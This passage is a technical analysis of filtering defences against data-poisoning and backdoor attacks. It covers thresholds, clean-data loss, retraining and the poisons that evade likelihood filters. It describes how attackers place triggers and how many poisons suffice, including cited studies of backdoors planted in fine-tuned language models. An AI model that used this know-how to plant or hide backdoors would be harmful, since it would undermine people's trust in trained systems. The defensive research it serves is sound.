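At fixed true and false positive rates, the number of clean examples lost per poison removed is nearly proportional to 1/π when the poisoned fraction π is small. If Bob's filter catches 95% of poisons, its false positive rate must be below 0.96% at 1% poisoning, and below 0.095% at 0.1%, for him to lose no more clean examples than he removes poisons. In two dimensions, that means moving the cut-off from about 3.05 to 3.73. The filter would then still catch 95% of poisons only if their centre were about 5.3 from the class mean instead of 4.6.

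Most datasets that Bob checks may contain no poisons. In Li and colleagues' email experiment, the BIC defence removed 1.8% of the emails when there was no attack, while the nearest-neighbour defence removed 7.5%. Müller and colleagues' posterior filter removed an average of 1.9% over seven clean datasets. The selection rules in *TraceGuard* sometimes flagged examples in clean image-caption data.

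The false positive rate can also vary with the random seed used for training. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports five runs of a clustering detector on clean CIFAR-10 that differed only in this seed. In two of them, the detector flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images, and in the other three it flagged none. On a set of chest X-rays, it flagged no clean images with any of the five seeds.

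### Rules for setting the threshold

Thresholds can come from five sources, and these demand different knowledge of the poisoning rate:

| Rule | What it relies on | What Bob must know about the poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed T | A density value that suits every class | Nothing to apply it, but the best T depends on the rate |
| Quantile per class | A good ranking within each class | An upper limit on the share of poisons in the worst class |
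| Chi-square cut-off | Gaussian features and accurate estimates | Only that poisons are too rare to distort the estimates |
| Valley between two modes | Two visible peaks in the scores | That there are enough poisons to form a peak |
| Trusted validation set | Known clean examples | Nothing to fix the false positive rate |

Fixing the false positive rate does not tell Bob what it should be. Suppose that leaving a poison in the data costs him c times as much as losing a clean example, and that the possible poisons resemble class k. He minimises the expected cost by discarding an example labelled y when

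p(f(x)|y) / p(f(x)|k) < cπ / (1 − π)

where π is the share of poisons among the examples with that label. At 1% poisoning and c = 1, the other class has to be 99 times as likely before he should discard the example. Li and colleagues discard an example as soon as another class explains it better, which corresponds to a threshold of 1. At 1% poisoning, that is the best choice only if a remaining poison is 99 times as costly as a lost clean example. With class means 6 apart, this rule loses just 0.13% of clean examples, but with means 2.33 apart it loses 12%.

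#### One fixed T

A class with a wide spread has a lower density everywhere near its centre than a narrow class, so a single T treats their clean examples unequally. In two dimensions, a class with standard deviation σ in each direction has a peak density of 1/(2πσ²), where π is now the circle constant. The rule p(f(x)|y) > T then discards a share 2πσ²T of its clean examples, which grows with the variance. If Bob instead uses the identity covariance for every class, as Yaseen and colleagues did, T becomes the same radius for all classes, and the inequality is worse. The following shares apply at T = 0.0016:

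| Standard deviation of the class | Clean loss with the correct variance | Clean loss with the identity covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 0.000001% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 32% |

High dimensions make the problem severe even when Bob knows the correct variances. With 512 features, a class whose standard deviation is 10% larger than another's has a peak density 10²¹ times lower. A threshold T that discards 1% of the narrower class discards about 73% of the wider one.

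Dey and Islam had a similar problem with SPECTRE, a detector that fits a separate robust covariance to each class. On the dog-to-cat attack, they first removed the 2,728 highest-scoring examples from the whole dataset. Of these, 2,372 came from outside the class that held 1,499 of the 1,500 poisons, and the true positive rate was only 23.3%. When they removed the same number of examples from that class alone, the rate rose to 80.5%.

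A fixed threshold is easier to justify when the score has a direct meaning. Dey and Islam's neighbour check uses a threshold of 0.5, so it discards an example if more than half of its nearest neighbours have a different label. With 20 neighbours, the score can take only 21 values, which limits how finely Bob can adjust the threshold. On the truck-to-deer attack, 396 examples tied at the most suspicious value, so he could not use the score to decide which of them to remove first.

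#### A quantile per class

Discarding the lowest-scoring share Q of every class treats wide and narrow classes alike. It also discards that share even when there are no poisons. Suppose ten classes have 5,000 examples each and one of them contains 500 poisons. Bob must set Q to at least 10% to remove them all. At 10%, he discards 5,000 examples, of which at least 4,500 are clean, however well his score ranks the poisons.

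SPECTRE normally uses the number of poisons to decide how many examples to remove, but a real defender would not know that number. When Dey and Islam had it remove 20% of every class, the truck-to-deer attack succeeded about 1% of the time. But with 1,500 poisons in the dataset, at least 8,500 of the 10,000 removed examples were clean. Their class-mean check removed 6% of the data and gave higher clean accuracy and a lower attack success rate.

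The exact quantile matters less when the poisoned class is known. Sabolić and colleagues ran GSSD with six combinations of the share of examples to keep and the share to relabel, keeping between 15% and 40% of the target class. Attack success stayed at or below 1.2% for all four attacks.

#### A chi-square cut-off

If a class is Gaussian with d features, the squared distances of its clean examples, measured with the correct covariance, follow a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. Bob can set the threshold at the value that 99% of these distances stay below, which is 9.2 for two features and 589 for 512. This threshold adjusts to the width of each class and should discard 1% of the clean examples, and Bob doesn't need to know the poisoning rate to set it.

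The 1% rate depends on a good fit, particularly in high dimensions. If the true variance is 10% larger than Bob's estimate in every direction, the cut-off discards 1.5% of clean examples with two features and about 23% with 512. Normalising the features may reduce the error, but Bob would still need known clean examples to measure the actual rate. If poisons inflate the estimated covariance, the cut-off discards fewer than 1% of clean examples and can miss the poisons.

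#### The valley between two modes

If clean examples and poisons form separate peaks in a histogram of scores, Bob can put the threshold in the dip between them. A visible dip requires more separation when poisons are rare. For two Gaussian groups of scores with the same standard deviation, and with unlimited data, the distance between their means must exceed the following:

| Share of poisons | Separation needed for a dip, in standard deviations |
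|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 4.7 |

Looking for a dip in the scores is not enough in a finite sample, because chance can create dips or fill them in. To find distorted poisons, GSSD uses a histogram with 30 bins and looks for the lowest bin to the left of a preset point. On the 30-class ImageNet subset with 10% poisoning, Sabolić and colleagues found that moving this point too far to the right made GSSD flag the clean class "mosque" as well as the poisoned class "acorn".

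Part of GSSD searches for poisons near their original classes. This part averages a density over whole classes, so it doesn't need to find a valley, but it still needs enough poisons. On CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 50 images, GSSD failed to identify the target class and filtered nothing. The BadNets attack then succeeded 99.06% of the time, the same rate as without a defence.

Müller and colleagues look for a steep rise instead of a dip. They sort the examples by the posterior of the claimed label, put the threshold where the values climb fastest, and retrain on what remains. After two rounds, the method estimated the poisoning rate at 9.2% on average when the true rate was 10%, and at 5.7% when it was 5%. The filtering seems less accurate than these estimates. At 10% poisoning, the missed poisons made up 2.2% of the whole dataset, so the filter missed about 22% of the poisons.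 On a spam dataset, it missed 55%.

Another option is to fit a mixture to the scores. *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* (2026) fits three Gaussians to average training losses, one each for correct labels, difficult examples and wrong labels. It then scores each example by the probability that it belongs to the component with the highest mean. The middle component should keep some difficult but clean examples from being mistaken for mislabeled ones. But a mixture always has a component with the highest mean, even if the data contain no wrong labels.

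#### A trusted validation set

If Bob has a set of examples known to be clean, he can choose the threshold that discards 5% of them and expect it to discard about 5% of other clean examples from the same source. He doesn't need to fit a Gaussian or know the poisoning rate. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) tests this approach on a detector of triggered prompts to language models. With a threshold set on about 100 harmless prompts, the detector caught 99–100% of the triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 5–8% of other harmless prompts.

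A small set of trusted examples gives only a rough threshold. With 100 examples and a target of 5%, the actual false positive rate typically varies by about 2 percentage points. A target of 0.1%, which Bob would need for rare poisons, requires at least about 1,000 examples. If he sets a separate threshold for each of ten classes, he needs about 10,000.

The trusted examples must also resemble the data that Bob wants to filter. Müller and colleagues tested a distance-based outlier detector whose threshold came from the 95th or 99th percentile of trusted data. On a task with three MNIST digits, it discarded clean examples amounting to 12.5% of the whole dataset, far more than the 5% or 1% those percentiles would suggest. Setting the threshold with the same trusted examples used to fit the density can cause this kind of error, because those examples tend to lie closer to the fitted mean than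 new clean examples do. Bob can reduce this risk by using separate trusted examples for the two steps.

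## Training on what remains

After Bob drops the examples below his threshold, he trains on the remaining ones. These usually still include some poisons, and the harm they do depends on how many there are and how he trains.

### New head, whole network or fresh start

Bob can freeze Charlie's network and train only a new last layer, called the head. He can also fine-tune every layer, or train a new network from scratch.

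With frozen features, a poison affects the model only through its position in feature space. A collision poison that survives filtering is still dangerous, since Shafahi and colleagues needed just one per target when they retrained only the last layer. A relabelled truck with a small trigger is less of a threat if the trigger barely changes its features. The head then receives almost the same input with and without the trigger, so it can learn little of the backdoor, and the poison acts like an ordinary labelling error.

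A head is less likely to fit a single odd example when it has a lot of other data to fit. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this through memorization. For a training example (x, y), they define it as

P(model classifies x as y | trained with the example) − P(model classifies x as y | trained without it)

A value near 1 means that the model gets the label right only because it trained on that example. They estimated these values by training 4,000 ResNet-50 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100. Of the 50,000 images, 18,099 had a value above 0.25. They then trained 4,000 new heads on the frozen features of one network that had trained on all the images, and only 38 images had a value above 0.25. Each head had to fit 35,000 examples, whereas the head in Shafahi and colleagues' test had more weights than examples and could fit any label.

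The heads memorized so little partly because the frozen network had already memorized the odd examples, placing them close to others with the same label in feature space. If Bob has already fine-tuned the network on the unfiltered data, training a new head may not remove the poisons' influence from the layers below. He should restart from Charlie's original weights.

Fine-tuning every layer weakens a single collision poison, but it also lets the network develop features that respond to a trigger. Training from scratch should disable most collision poisons, because they transfer poorly to new networks, but it gives no such protection against backdoors.

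### How many survivors are enough

Sabolić and colleagues trained undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers with different numbers of poisons. Their attack success rates indicate what might happen if a filter left that many behind:

| Poisons in the training set | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1%) | 99.06% | – | – |
| 500 (1%) | 99.96% | 94.52% | 60.05% |
| 2,500 (5%) | 100% | 99.34% | 95.70% |
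| 5,000 (10%) | 100% | 99.69% | 99.00% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, BadNets was the only attack that worked. If a filter removes 99% of 5,000 BadNets poisons, the remaining 50 could still produce an almost perfect backdoor. Removing 90% of WaNet poisons would cut attack success from 99% to about 60%. These estimates treat the surviving poisons as a random sample, but the filter leaves the ones that look most typical of their label, which may be more or less potent than the rest.

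If an attack needs m poisons and Alice inserts n, the filter's true positive rate must exceed 1 − m/n to stop it. Alice can raise this threshold by inserting more poisons, but someone is then more likely to notice.

Plenty of clean data does not reliably dilute the effect of poisons that survive filtering. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments in which the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo was fine-tuned to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present. The number of poisons largely determined attack success, and the amount of clean data made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter language model. No run with fewer than 750 poisons installed the backdoor, even when poisons made up almost half the data, but installation became common from about 1,000.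 Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the training loss did not predict it.

Clean data can even help the attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisons could fail to install a backdoor when used alone, yet install one reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. This happened in language models and in an image classifier. A model trained only on poisons could fit them by misbehaving all the time or only when it sees the trigger, and the clean examples rule out misbehaving all the time. So Bob can't show that his suspect examples are harmless by fine-tuning a model on them alone.

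The number of poisons an attack needs also varies between datasets. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) compares poisoning rates from 0.5% to 10%. On IMDB film reviews, attack success was already close to 100% at a rate of 1–2%. On a hate-speech dataset, it rose from 0% at the lowest rate to about 60% at the highest. If 10% of the training data were poisoned, a filter that removed 95% of the poisons might therefore stop the attack on the hate-speech data, while one that removed 80–90% would do little for the film reviews.

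### Fine-tuning on relabelled suspects

GSSD, the defence that fits a density to each class in self-supervised feature space, shows how much the training after a filter can matter. Sabolić and colleagues tested its stages separately on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate was 10% for the first three attacks and 1% for Adap-Patch, which aims to keep poisons from separating in feature space. The table gives the attack success rate after each kind of training:

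| Training | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the poisoned data | 100% | 98.32% | 99.12% | 80.95% |
| All the poisoned data, then fine-tuning on relabelled suspects | 1.48% | 1.30% | 3.47% | 8.01% |
| Kept data only | 95.92% | 51.00% | 5.30% | 0.18% |
| Kept data and relabelled suspects together | 3.69% | 10.47% | 2.58% | 0.10% |
| Kept data, then fine-tuning on relabelled suspects (full GSSD) | 0.14% | 0.77% | 1.35% | 0.23% |

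Filtering alone stopped Adap-Patch and nearly stopped WaNet, but BadNets still succeeded 95.92% of the time and Blend 51.00%. Some poisons presumably survived among the 3,000 target-class images that GSSD kept. Since 50 BadNets poisons can produce a working backdoor, the filter could have had a true positive rate of 99% and still failed.

Fine-tuning for two passes through about 1,500 images at a low learning rate then reduced attack success to 0.14% for BadNets and 0.77% for Blend. Most of these images still carried the trigger but had many different labels, none of them the attacker's target, so training on them broke the network's association between the trigger and the target label.

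The second row is perhaps more surprising, because the classifier trained on every poison and fine-tuning on the relabelled suspects still cut attack success to between 1.3% and 8%. For this to work, the filter only had to find a modest number of poisons with confidence. Removing most poisons first helped further, especially against Adap-Patch.

Relabelling can break the backdoor even when most of the new labels are wrong. Against Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, GSSD's new labels were 42.1% and 36.5% accurate, yet attack success stayed below 0.25%. Sabolić and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to how closely these attacks make poisons resemble clean target images. The fixed shares also lower accuracy, because GSSD relabelled 825 images when the data contained 500 poisons. If the measurement covers every relabelled image, at most 61% of the new labels can be right.

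### The cost in accuracy

Sabolić and colleagues compared clean accuracy without and with GSSD at its default split, which keeps 30% of a suspected class, relabels 15% and ignores the rest:

| Poisoning rate | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.2% → 91.2% | 95.2% → 91.7% | 94.7% → 91.1% |
| 5% | 94.5% → 93.5% | 94.7% → 93.5% | 94.4% → 93.4% |
| 10% | 95.0% → 91.7% | 94.6% → 92.2% | 94.5% → 93.7% |
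| 15% | 94.5% → 92.8% | 94.3% → 92.1% | 94.2% → 93.0% |
| 20% | 94.5% → 91.6% | 94.4% → 89.6% | 94.1% → 92.5% |

Attack success with GSSD never exceeded 1.9%. The defence had serious drawbacks even at the lowest poisoning rate, where the fixed shares keep only 1,650 images of the target class and mislabel hundreds of clean images.

Much of the loss in clean accuracy seems to come from fine-tuning. When the stages were tested separately, dropping data lowered clean accuracy from 94.5% to 93.8% for BadNets and from 94.2% to 94.0% for Blend. Fine-tuning then lowered it to 91.7% and 92.2%. This may be because the relabelled set contains no examples labelled as the target class, so the network isn't trained to recognise that class during the two fine-tuning passes. Training on the kept and relabelled images together left accuracy at 93.8% and 93.5%, which fits this explanation.

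A test of other splits suggests that wrong labels contribute too. Sabolić and colleagues kept 40% of the class and relabelled another 15%, 30% or 40%. Under Adap-Blend, with 1% poisoning, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 89.1% and then 87.4% as the relabelled share grew. At 40%, GSSD mislabelled at least 1,700 clean images. Under BadNets, with 10% poisoning, accuracy was 92.6%, 93.4% and 92.9%, so relabelling more images did no visible harm when most of them could be poisons.

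Small differences in these tables mean little. For the default split, Sabolić and colleagues report 92.7% accuracy under Adap-Blend in one table and 91.3% in another.

### Removing clean data when there is no attack

A filter can also discard clean examples from a dataset that contains no poisons. Li and colleagues ran their BIC defence, which moves examples to whichever class explains them better, on the unpoisoned TREC05 emails. They report that it removed 789 of the 17,486 training emails (4.5%), but their results table gives a false positive rate of 1.77%, which would be about 310 emails, so the real loss is uncertain.

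Most of the removed emails seem to have been ambiguous. Their average log-likelihood was −880 under the model of legitimate email and −853 under the model of spam. A support vector machine trained without them classified only 58.6% of them correctly, little better than guessing. Some may have had wrong labels to begin with.

Removing them slightly raised test accuracy for all three classifiers, from 95.2% to 96.8% for the support vector machine, from 96.2% to 97.0% for logistic regression, and from 96.3% to 97.0% for a recurrent neural network. The nearest-neighbour defence, which discarded more of the same emails, reduced the support vector machine's accuracy to 90.0%, so discarding clean data does not generally help.

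The BIC defence did not always improve accuracy either. Li and colleagues report that on unpoisoned MNIST, it lowered the support vector machine's accuracy from 96.2% to 95.4%, although it slightly improved the accuracy of logistic regression and a neural network.

### Rare examples and small groups

Feldman and Zhang's work suggests that filtering can lower accuracy. Many datasets contain a long tail of unusual examples, such as a species photographed from a rare angle. A network may have to memorise its only training example of a rare type to recognise that type at test time. This useful example may be indistinguishable from a mislabelled one by any statistical test on the training data.

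To look for such cases, they estimated how much each memorized training image raised the accuracy on each test image of the same class. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs with a strong effect, involving 888 test images. For 774 of those test images, only one training image had a strong effect.

They then removed all the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

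This experiment probably overstates a filter's effect, because Feldman and Zhang chose the images for their effect on the test set. The strongest pairs were also mostly near-duplicates, which are common in CIFAR-100. ImageNet offers a fairer comparison. About 32% of its training images had a memorization value of at least 0.3, and removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. A likelihood filter would probably discard many memorized images, because they are a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled examples, but these experiments did not select images by likelihood.

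The two sets of results are compatible. Removal should help, or do no harm, when the discarded examples are ambiguous or mislabelled and many similar examples remain. TREC05, for example, has more than 8,000 emails in each of its two classes. On MNIST, which has thousands of fairly similar images per digit, Feldman and Zhang found only 35 strong pairs. Removal should hurt when classes are varied and have few examples, as in CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class.

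The choice of score should matter too. The BIC defence targets examples that fit another class better, including many ambiguous ones. A plain likelihood threshold also discards clean examples that resemble nothing else in the data, and these may be the only examples of their kind.

Overall accuracy can hide such a loss when it falls on a small group. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested EPIC, which drops examples whose training gradients are isolated from the others. One task was to classify celebrity photographs as blond or not blond, and blond men were the smallest group. EPIC removed almost all the poisons, but it also removed most of the photographs of blond men at about the same rate.

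The researchers compared ordinary EPIC with two modified versions. Each figure is an average over three runs with a backdoor attack:

| Treatment of the smallest group | Accuracy on the worst group | Overall accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC never removes it | 54.8% | 93.9% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary EPIC | 40.5% | 94.0% | 0.1% |
| EPIC removes it as early as possible | 34.8% | 93.7% | 0.0% |

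Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the defence had done no harm. The first row also shows that EPIC could stop the attack without removing blond men, but it needed group labels, which Bob may not have. On a smaller dataset of birds, the same comparison gave 59.0% and 55.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

EPIC is not a likelihood filter, so these figures do not transfer directly, but the same problem seems likely. With one Gaussian per class, a small cluster of clean images far from the class mean has a low likelihood for the same reason that a cluster of poisons does. A density ratio might also reject blond men if their features resemble those of men with dark hair. A mixture with several Gaussians per class could keep a small clean group by giving it its own component, but it could keep poisons the same way.

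### Alternatives to dropping

**Down-weighting** gives an example a weight between 0 (dropped) and 1 (fully kept) in the training loss, so Bob retains some benefit from rare clean examples. But 500 poisons with a weight of 0.1 affect the network roughly as much as 50 at full weight, at least early in training, and 50 were enough for the BadNets attack.

A related method, gradient shaping, limits every example's influence without identifying suspects. It caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. Li and colleagues compared it with their filter on TREC05, adding legitimate emails labelled as spam. The table shows the accuracy of the support vector machine:

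| Poisons | No defence | Gradient shaping | BIC filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.22% | 96.45% | 96.84% |
| 1,000 | 88.67% | 93.72% | 96.11% |
| 3,000 | 82.15% | 90.23% | 94.25% |
| 6,000 | 74.95% | 63.14% | 93.29% |

Gradient shaping helped against the smaller attacks but made the largest one worse. It can limit what each poison contributes, but thousands of poisons that shift the model in the same direction still add up. Its effect also depends on its settings. With values tuned for logistic regression, it reduced the recurrent network's accuracy from 96.3% to 83.4% even when there was no attack.

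Bob might instead try to protect small groups by giving hard examples more weight. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested a method that trains a first model, then repeats the examples it misclassified when training a second. On the celebrity photographs, the method selected 96.7% of the blond men and 99.9% of the poisons for repetition. The backdoor succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers prevented the method from repeating poisons. When they combined the method with EPIC, strict filtering left too few minority examples to repeat, while lenient filtering left poisons that the method then repeated.

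Relabelling turns detected poisons into training examples that counteract the backdoor, which dropping them cannot do. It needs a plausible alternative label, so GSSD doesn't use it for distorted poisons that lie far from every class. It is also riskier than dropping when the filter has many false positives, because relabelling a clean image trains the network on a wrong label, while dropping it only makes the training set smaller.

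With **human review**, the filter lists suspect examples and a person decides which to discard. This could save many rare examples. In the earlier calculation for 1% poisoning, the filter flagged 2,950 images, of which 475 were poisons. At ten seconds per image, checking all 2,950 would take about eight hours. Li and colleagues warn that the list may be long and costly to inspect, and that review works only for data people can judge, such as pictures, speech and text.

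A reviewer should easily spot a truck labelled "deer". But a collision poison looks like a dog and is labelled "dog", so even if the filter correctly flags it, the reviewer may conclude that nothing is wrong and put it back.

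## Poisons that look likely

The filter doesn't flag a poison whose features are ordinary for its claimed label, so a reviewer who sees only flagged examples will miss it. This can happen when the attacker's target already resembles the claimed class, or when the poison works through the training gradients instead of a feature collision. Attackers can also choose poisons that lie in high-density regions of the claimed class's feature distribution, or use so few that they barely affect any fitted distribution.

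### Targets close to the claimed class

A collision poison has nearly the same features as its target, so the filter effectively tests how typical the target is of the claimed class. Suppose again that there are two features, that dogs and fish have unit covariance, and that the target lies on the line between the two class means. The table gives the share of clean dogs that Bob must discard to catch a poison that matches the target exactly and carries the label "dog":

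| Distance between class means | Target's distance from the dog mean | Clean dogs lost with the likelihood | Clean dogs lost with the density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 (typical fish) | under 0.00001% | under 0.00001% |
| 6 | 3.1 (just on the fish side) | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3 (typical fish) | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.6 (just on the fish side) | 28% | 5.5% |

The last row is also the easiest case for the attacker, because the boundary only has to move slightly to misclassify the target. With means 3 apart, about 9% of fish lie on the correct side of the boundary but within half a standard deviation of it. An attacker who can choose the target has good reason to pick one of these.

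The likelihood gets much worse at catching poisons as the number of features grows. With 512 features, class means 3 apart and a threshold that discards 1% of clean dogs, it catches only about 2% of poisons that match randomly chosen fish, while the density ratio catches about 75%.

Dey and Islam's label-flipping tests show a similar effect on real images. Their class-mean check discarded far more clean images when the attacker relabelled dogs as cats than when they relabelled trucks as deer.

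### Influence through gradients

Some clean-label attacks don't need the poisons' features to collide with the target's. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) mentions two examples, MetaPoison and a method based on gradient matching. In gradient matching, the attacker alters images so that training on them changes the network's weights in roughly the same way as training on the target with the wrong label would.

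If Bob trains only the last layer, looking typical costs such a poison most of its influence. One training step on a poison x with label y changes the target t's score for class y by

η (1 − q_y) f(x)·f(t)

where η is the learning rate and q_y is the posterior that the network currently gives the poison's label. Suppose all features have length 1. A collision poison with q_y = 0.01 has nearly the same features as the target, so it changes the score by about 0.99η. An ordinary-looking dog with q_y = 0.99 and a product f(x)·f(t) of 0.3 changes it by 0.003η. The attacker would need about 330 such images to match one collision poison.

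This protection is weaker when Bob trains every layer. The updates to earlier layers depend on what those layers compute for the image, and two images with the same final features can still differ in earlier layers. Training from scratch is riskier still because the new network isn't yet confident about any image, so even a typical dog image has a large gradient at the start. Yaseen et al., Li et al. and Sabolić et al. did not test their density-based filters against gradient matching.

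### Beta Poisoning

Beta Poisoning chooses its poisons by maximising a class-conditional likelihood, so it appears to threaten a likelihood filter directly. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) designed the attack in *The Hammer and the Nut* to lower the overall accuracy of linear classifiers. Earlier attacks with this aim retrained the classifier many times to find damaging poisons, but Beta Poisoning needs no retraining, only a separate sample of similar data.

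However, the attack maximises the likelihood under the class the poison resembles, not the class on its label. In Bob's dataset, such a poison would sit where fish are densest and carry the label "dog". With enough of these poisons, no straight boundary can separate the classes.

Cinà and colleagues tested Beta Poisoning on pairs of MNIST digits, with 400 training images per pair, and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with 300. The classifiers were support vector machines and logistic regression trained on raw pixels. On MNIST, the attack did about as much damage as the slower attacks, and sometimes more when the classifier could fit its training examples closely. Because these models are small and linear, the results are weak evidence about deep networks.

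Gulciftci and Gursoy plotted the poisons and found them bunched together near the mean of the imitated class, far from the mean of the class they claimed. They built four defences on this observation:

- **Neighbour distance** flags an example whose nearest neighbours are unusually close. By default, the neighbours are the nearest tenth of the dataset.
- **Neighbour labels** compares the majority label in a small neighbourhood with that in one twice as large. A poison's closest neighbours are mostly other poisons with the same label, while those farther out are clean examples of the imitated class.
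- **Clustering** looks for the tight group near the wrong class's mean.
- **Mean distance** relies on a similar observation but uses a distance threshold.

The neighbour-distance and mean-distance defences detected every poison without flagging a clean example on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Clustering did so on MNIST and came close on CIFAR-10, while the neighbour-label defence flagged more clean examples. However, the defences were built for this one attack, and an attacker who spread the poisons out would probably weaken the neighbour-distance defence.

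None of the four defences is a likelihood filter, although the mean-distance defence comes closest. A likelihood filter might miss these poisons despite their wrong labels. Suppose there are 512 features with unit covariance, and the dog and fish means are 6 apart. A clean dog's squared distance from the dog mean averages 512. A poison exactly at the fish mean has a squared distance of 36, so it has a higher likelihood under "dog" than almost every real dog.

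The density ratio would easily detect the poison. Bob could also discard examples that are too close to the mean. The poison's squared distance from the mean is about 15 standard deviations below the average for clean dogs, so he would lose almost no clean data if the class were Gaussian.

### Too few poisons to notice

Rare poisons can defeat a defence that first has to find the poisoned class. GSSD, for example, filtered nothing when CIFAR-10 contained 50 BadNets poisons. The poisons made up about 1% of the images labelled as the target class, too few to spread that class's density noticeably over the other classes.

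Sabolić and colleagues ran three other defences on the same data:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 99.06% |
| GSSD | 95.2% | 99.06% |
| ABL | 84.3% | 99.51% |
| ASD | 93.1% | 93.43% |
| DBD | 91.5% | 2.45% |

DBD, the 2022 defence that also uses self-supervised features, stopped the attack but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Defending against 50 poisons is therefore possible. Unlike GSSD, DBD does not have to identify a target class first.

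Another experiment by Sabolić and colleagues also suggests that identifying the target class is the step most likely to fail. They replaced GSSD's densities with an ordinary classifier trained on the same self-supervised features, and GSSD could no longer identify that class. When they specified the class manually, GSSD reduced attack success to 0.05% for BadNets, 0.29% for Blend and 1.30% for WaNet. But those tests used a poisoning rate of 10%, so they don't show how well GSSD would rank 50 poisons with the class specified.

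A plain likelihood filter scores each example separately, so it has no such step to fail. Rare poisons also distort a fitted density less. In a class with 50 poisons and 5,000 clean images, the poisons' centre can be up to ten standard deviations from the mean under a fitted full covariance, compared with three when poisons make up 10% of the class. The filter's problem is that at the lower poisoning rate it can easily remove far more clean examples than poisons.

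### Attacks designed to avoid separation

Many defences assume that poisons separate from clean examples in feature space. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) questioned this assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* and designed two attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, to reduce the separation. Both attacks add "cover" images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The trigger alone then does not reliably predict the target class, so the network has to use the images' other features as well.

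Sabolić and colleagues reproduced both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisons and 1% cover images. Attack success rates were as follows:

| Defence | Adap-Patch | Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 64.9% |
| NAD | 2.96% | 2.11% |
| ABL | 0.00% | 81.93% |
| DBD | 1.77% | 99.97% |
| ASD | 100.0% | 93.90% |
| GSSD | 0.23% | 0.22% |

Three of the defences made Adap-Blend more successful than with no defence. GSSD stopped both attacks, and Sabolić and colleagues say this is because the poisons stayed near their original classes in self-supervised feature space. But they also say GSSD relabelled the same poisons poorly because the poisons were similar to clean target images. The two explanations seem at least partly incompatible.

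These results are encouraging, but Qi and colleagues did not design their attacks against GSSD, so Sabolić and colleagues designed a harder test. Their attacker has the clean training data and knows how GSSD trains its feature network. The attacker trains a similar network and searches for a trigger that brings the features of poisoned images as close as possible to the mean of the target class. The trigger covers the whole image at 20% opacity, which makes it less stealthy than a small patch. The attacker poisons 10% of the dataset.

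Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time and clean accuracy was 94.7%. With GSSD, which removed every poison, attack success fell to 0.27% and clean accuracy to 93.6%.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an attack on a density-based filter, but it doesn't show that a plain likelihood filter would have worked. GSSD classified the poisoning as disruptive, and a plain filter tends to keep disruptive poisons because they shape the density fitted to their own class. Sabolić and colleagues suspect that a strong trigger makes the poisoned images resemble one another, so they form their own cluster instead of blending into the target class.

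The attack used in the test could also be stronger in some obvious ways. It aimed only for the mean of the target class and did nothing to keep the poisons from clustering. It also did not optimise against the scores GSSD uses, or combine its trigger with the low poisoning rate at which GSSD had already failed. Defenders who design their own adaptive attack have little incentive to keep improving it once their defence stops it.

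### Where a trigger works best

Two papers from May 2026 analyse where an attacker should place poisons. Neither reports a test of a likelihood filter, but both make it possible to work out what likelihoods such a filter would assign to the poisons.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, study a simple model with two classes, one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance. The attacker takes examples from one class, shifts their features by a distance α in a fixed direction, and relabels them as the other class. A linear classifier then trains on the mixture. For the squared loss, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger is approximately

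aα / (b + cα²)

where a, b and c are positive and do not depend on α. The weight rises to a peak at α = √(b/c) and then falls. Beyond the peak, the classifier finds the poisons so easy to classify that they hardly affect its weights. Attack success, measured with a fixed trigger at test time, also peaks and declines.

The trigger is most effective in the direction in which clean data vary least. Flynn and colleagues observed the same patterns in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poisons, averaging over 25 runs.

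For a filter that knows the clean covariance, the best direction for the attack is also the most conspicuous. If the class means are δ apart and the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between them, the squared distance from the poisons' centre to the mean of their claimed class is

δ² + α²/s²

where s² is the variance in the trigger direction. With α = 0.5, a trigger adds 0.25 to the squared distance if s² is 1, and 25 if s² is 0.01. The identity covariance adds 0.25 in both cases, so Yaseen and colleagues' version of the filter would miss this signal.

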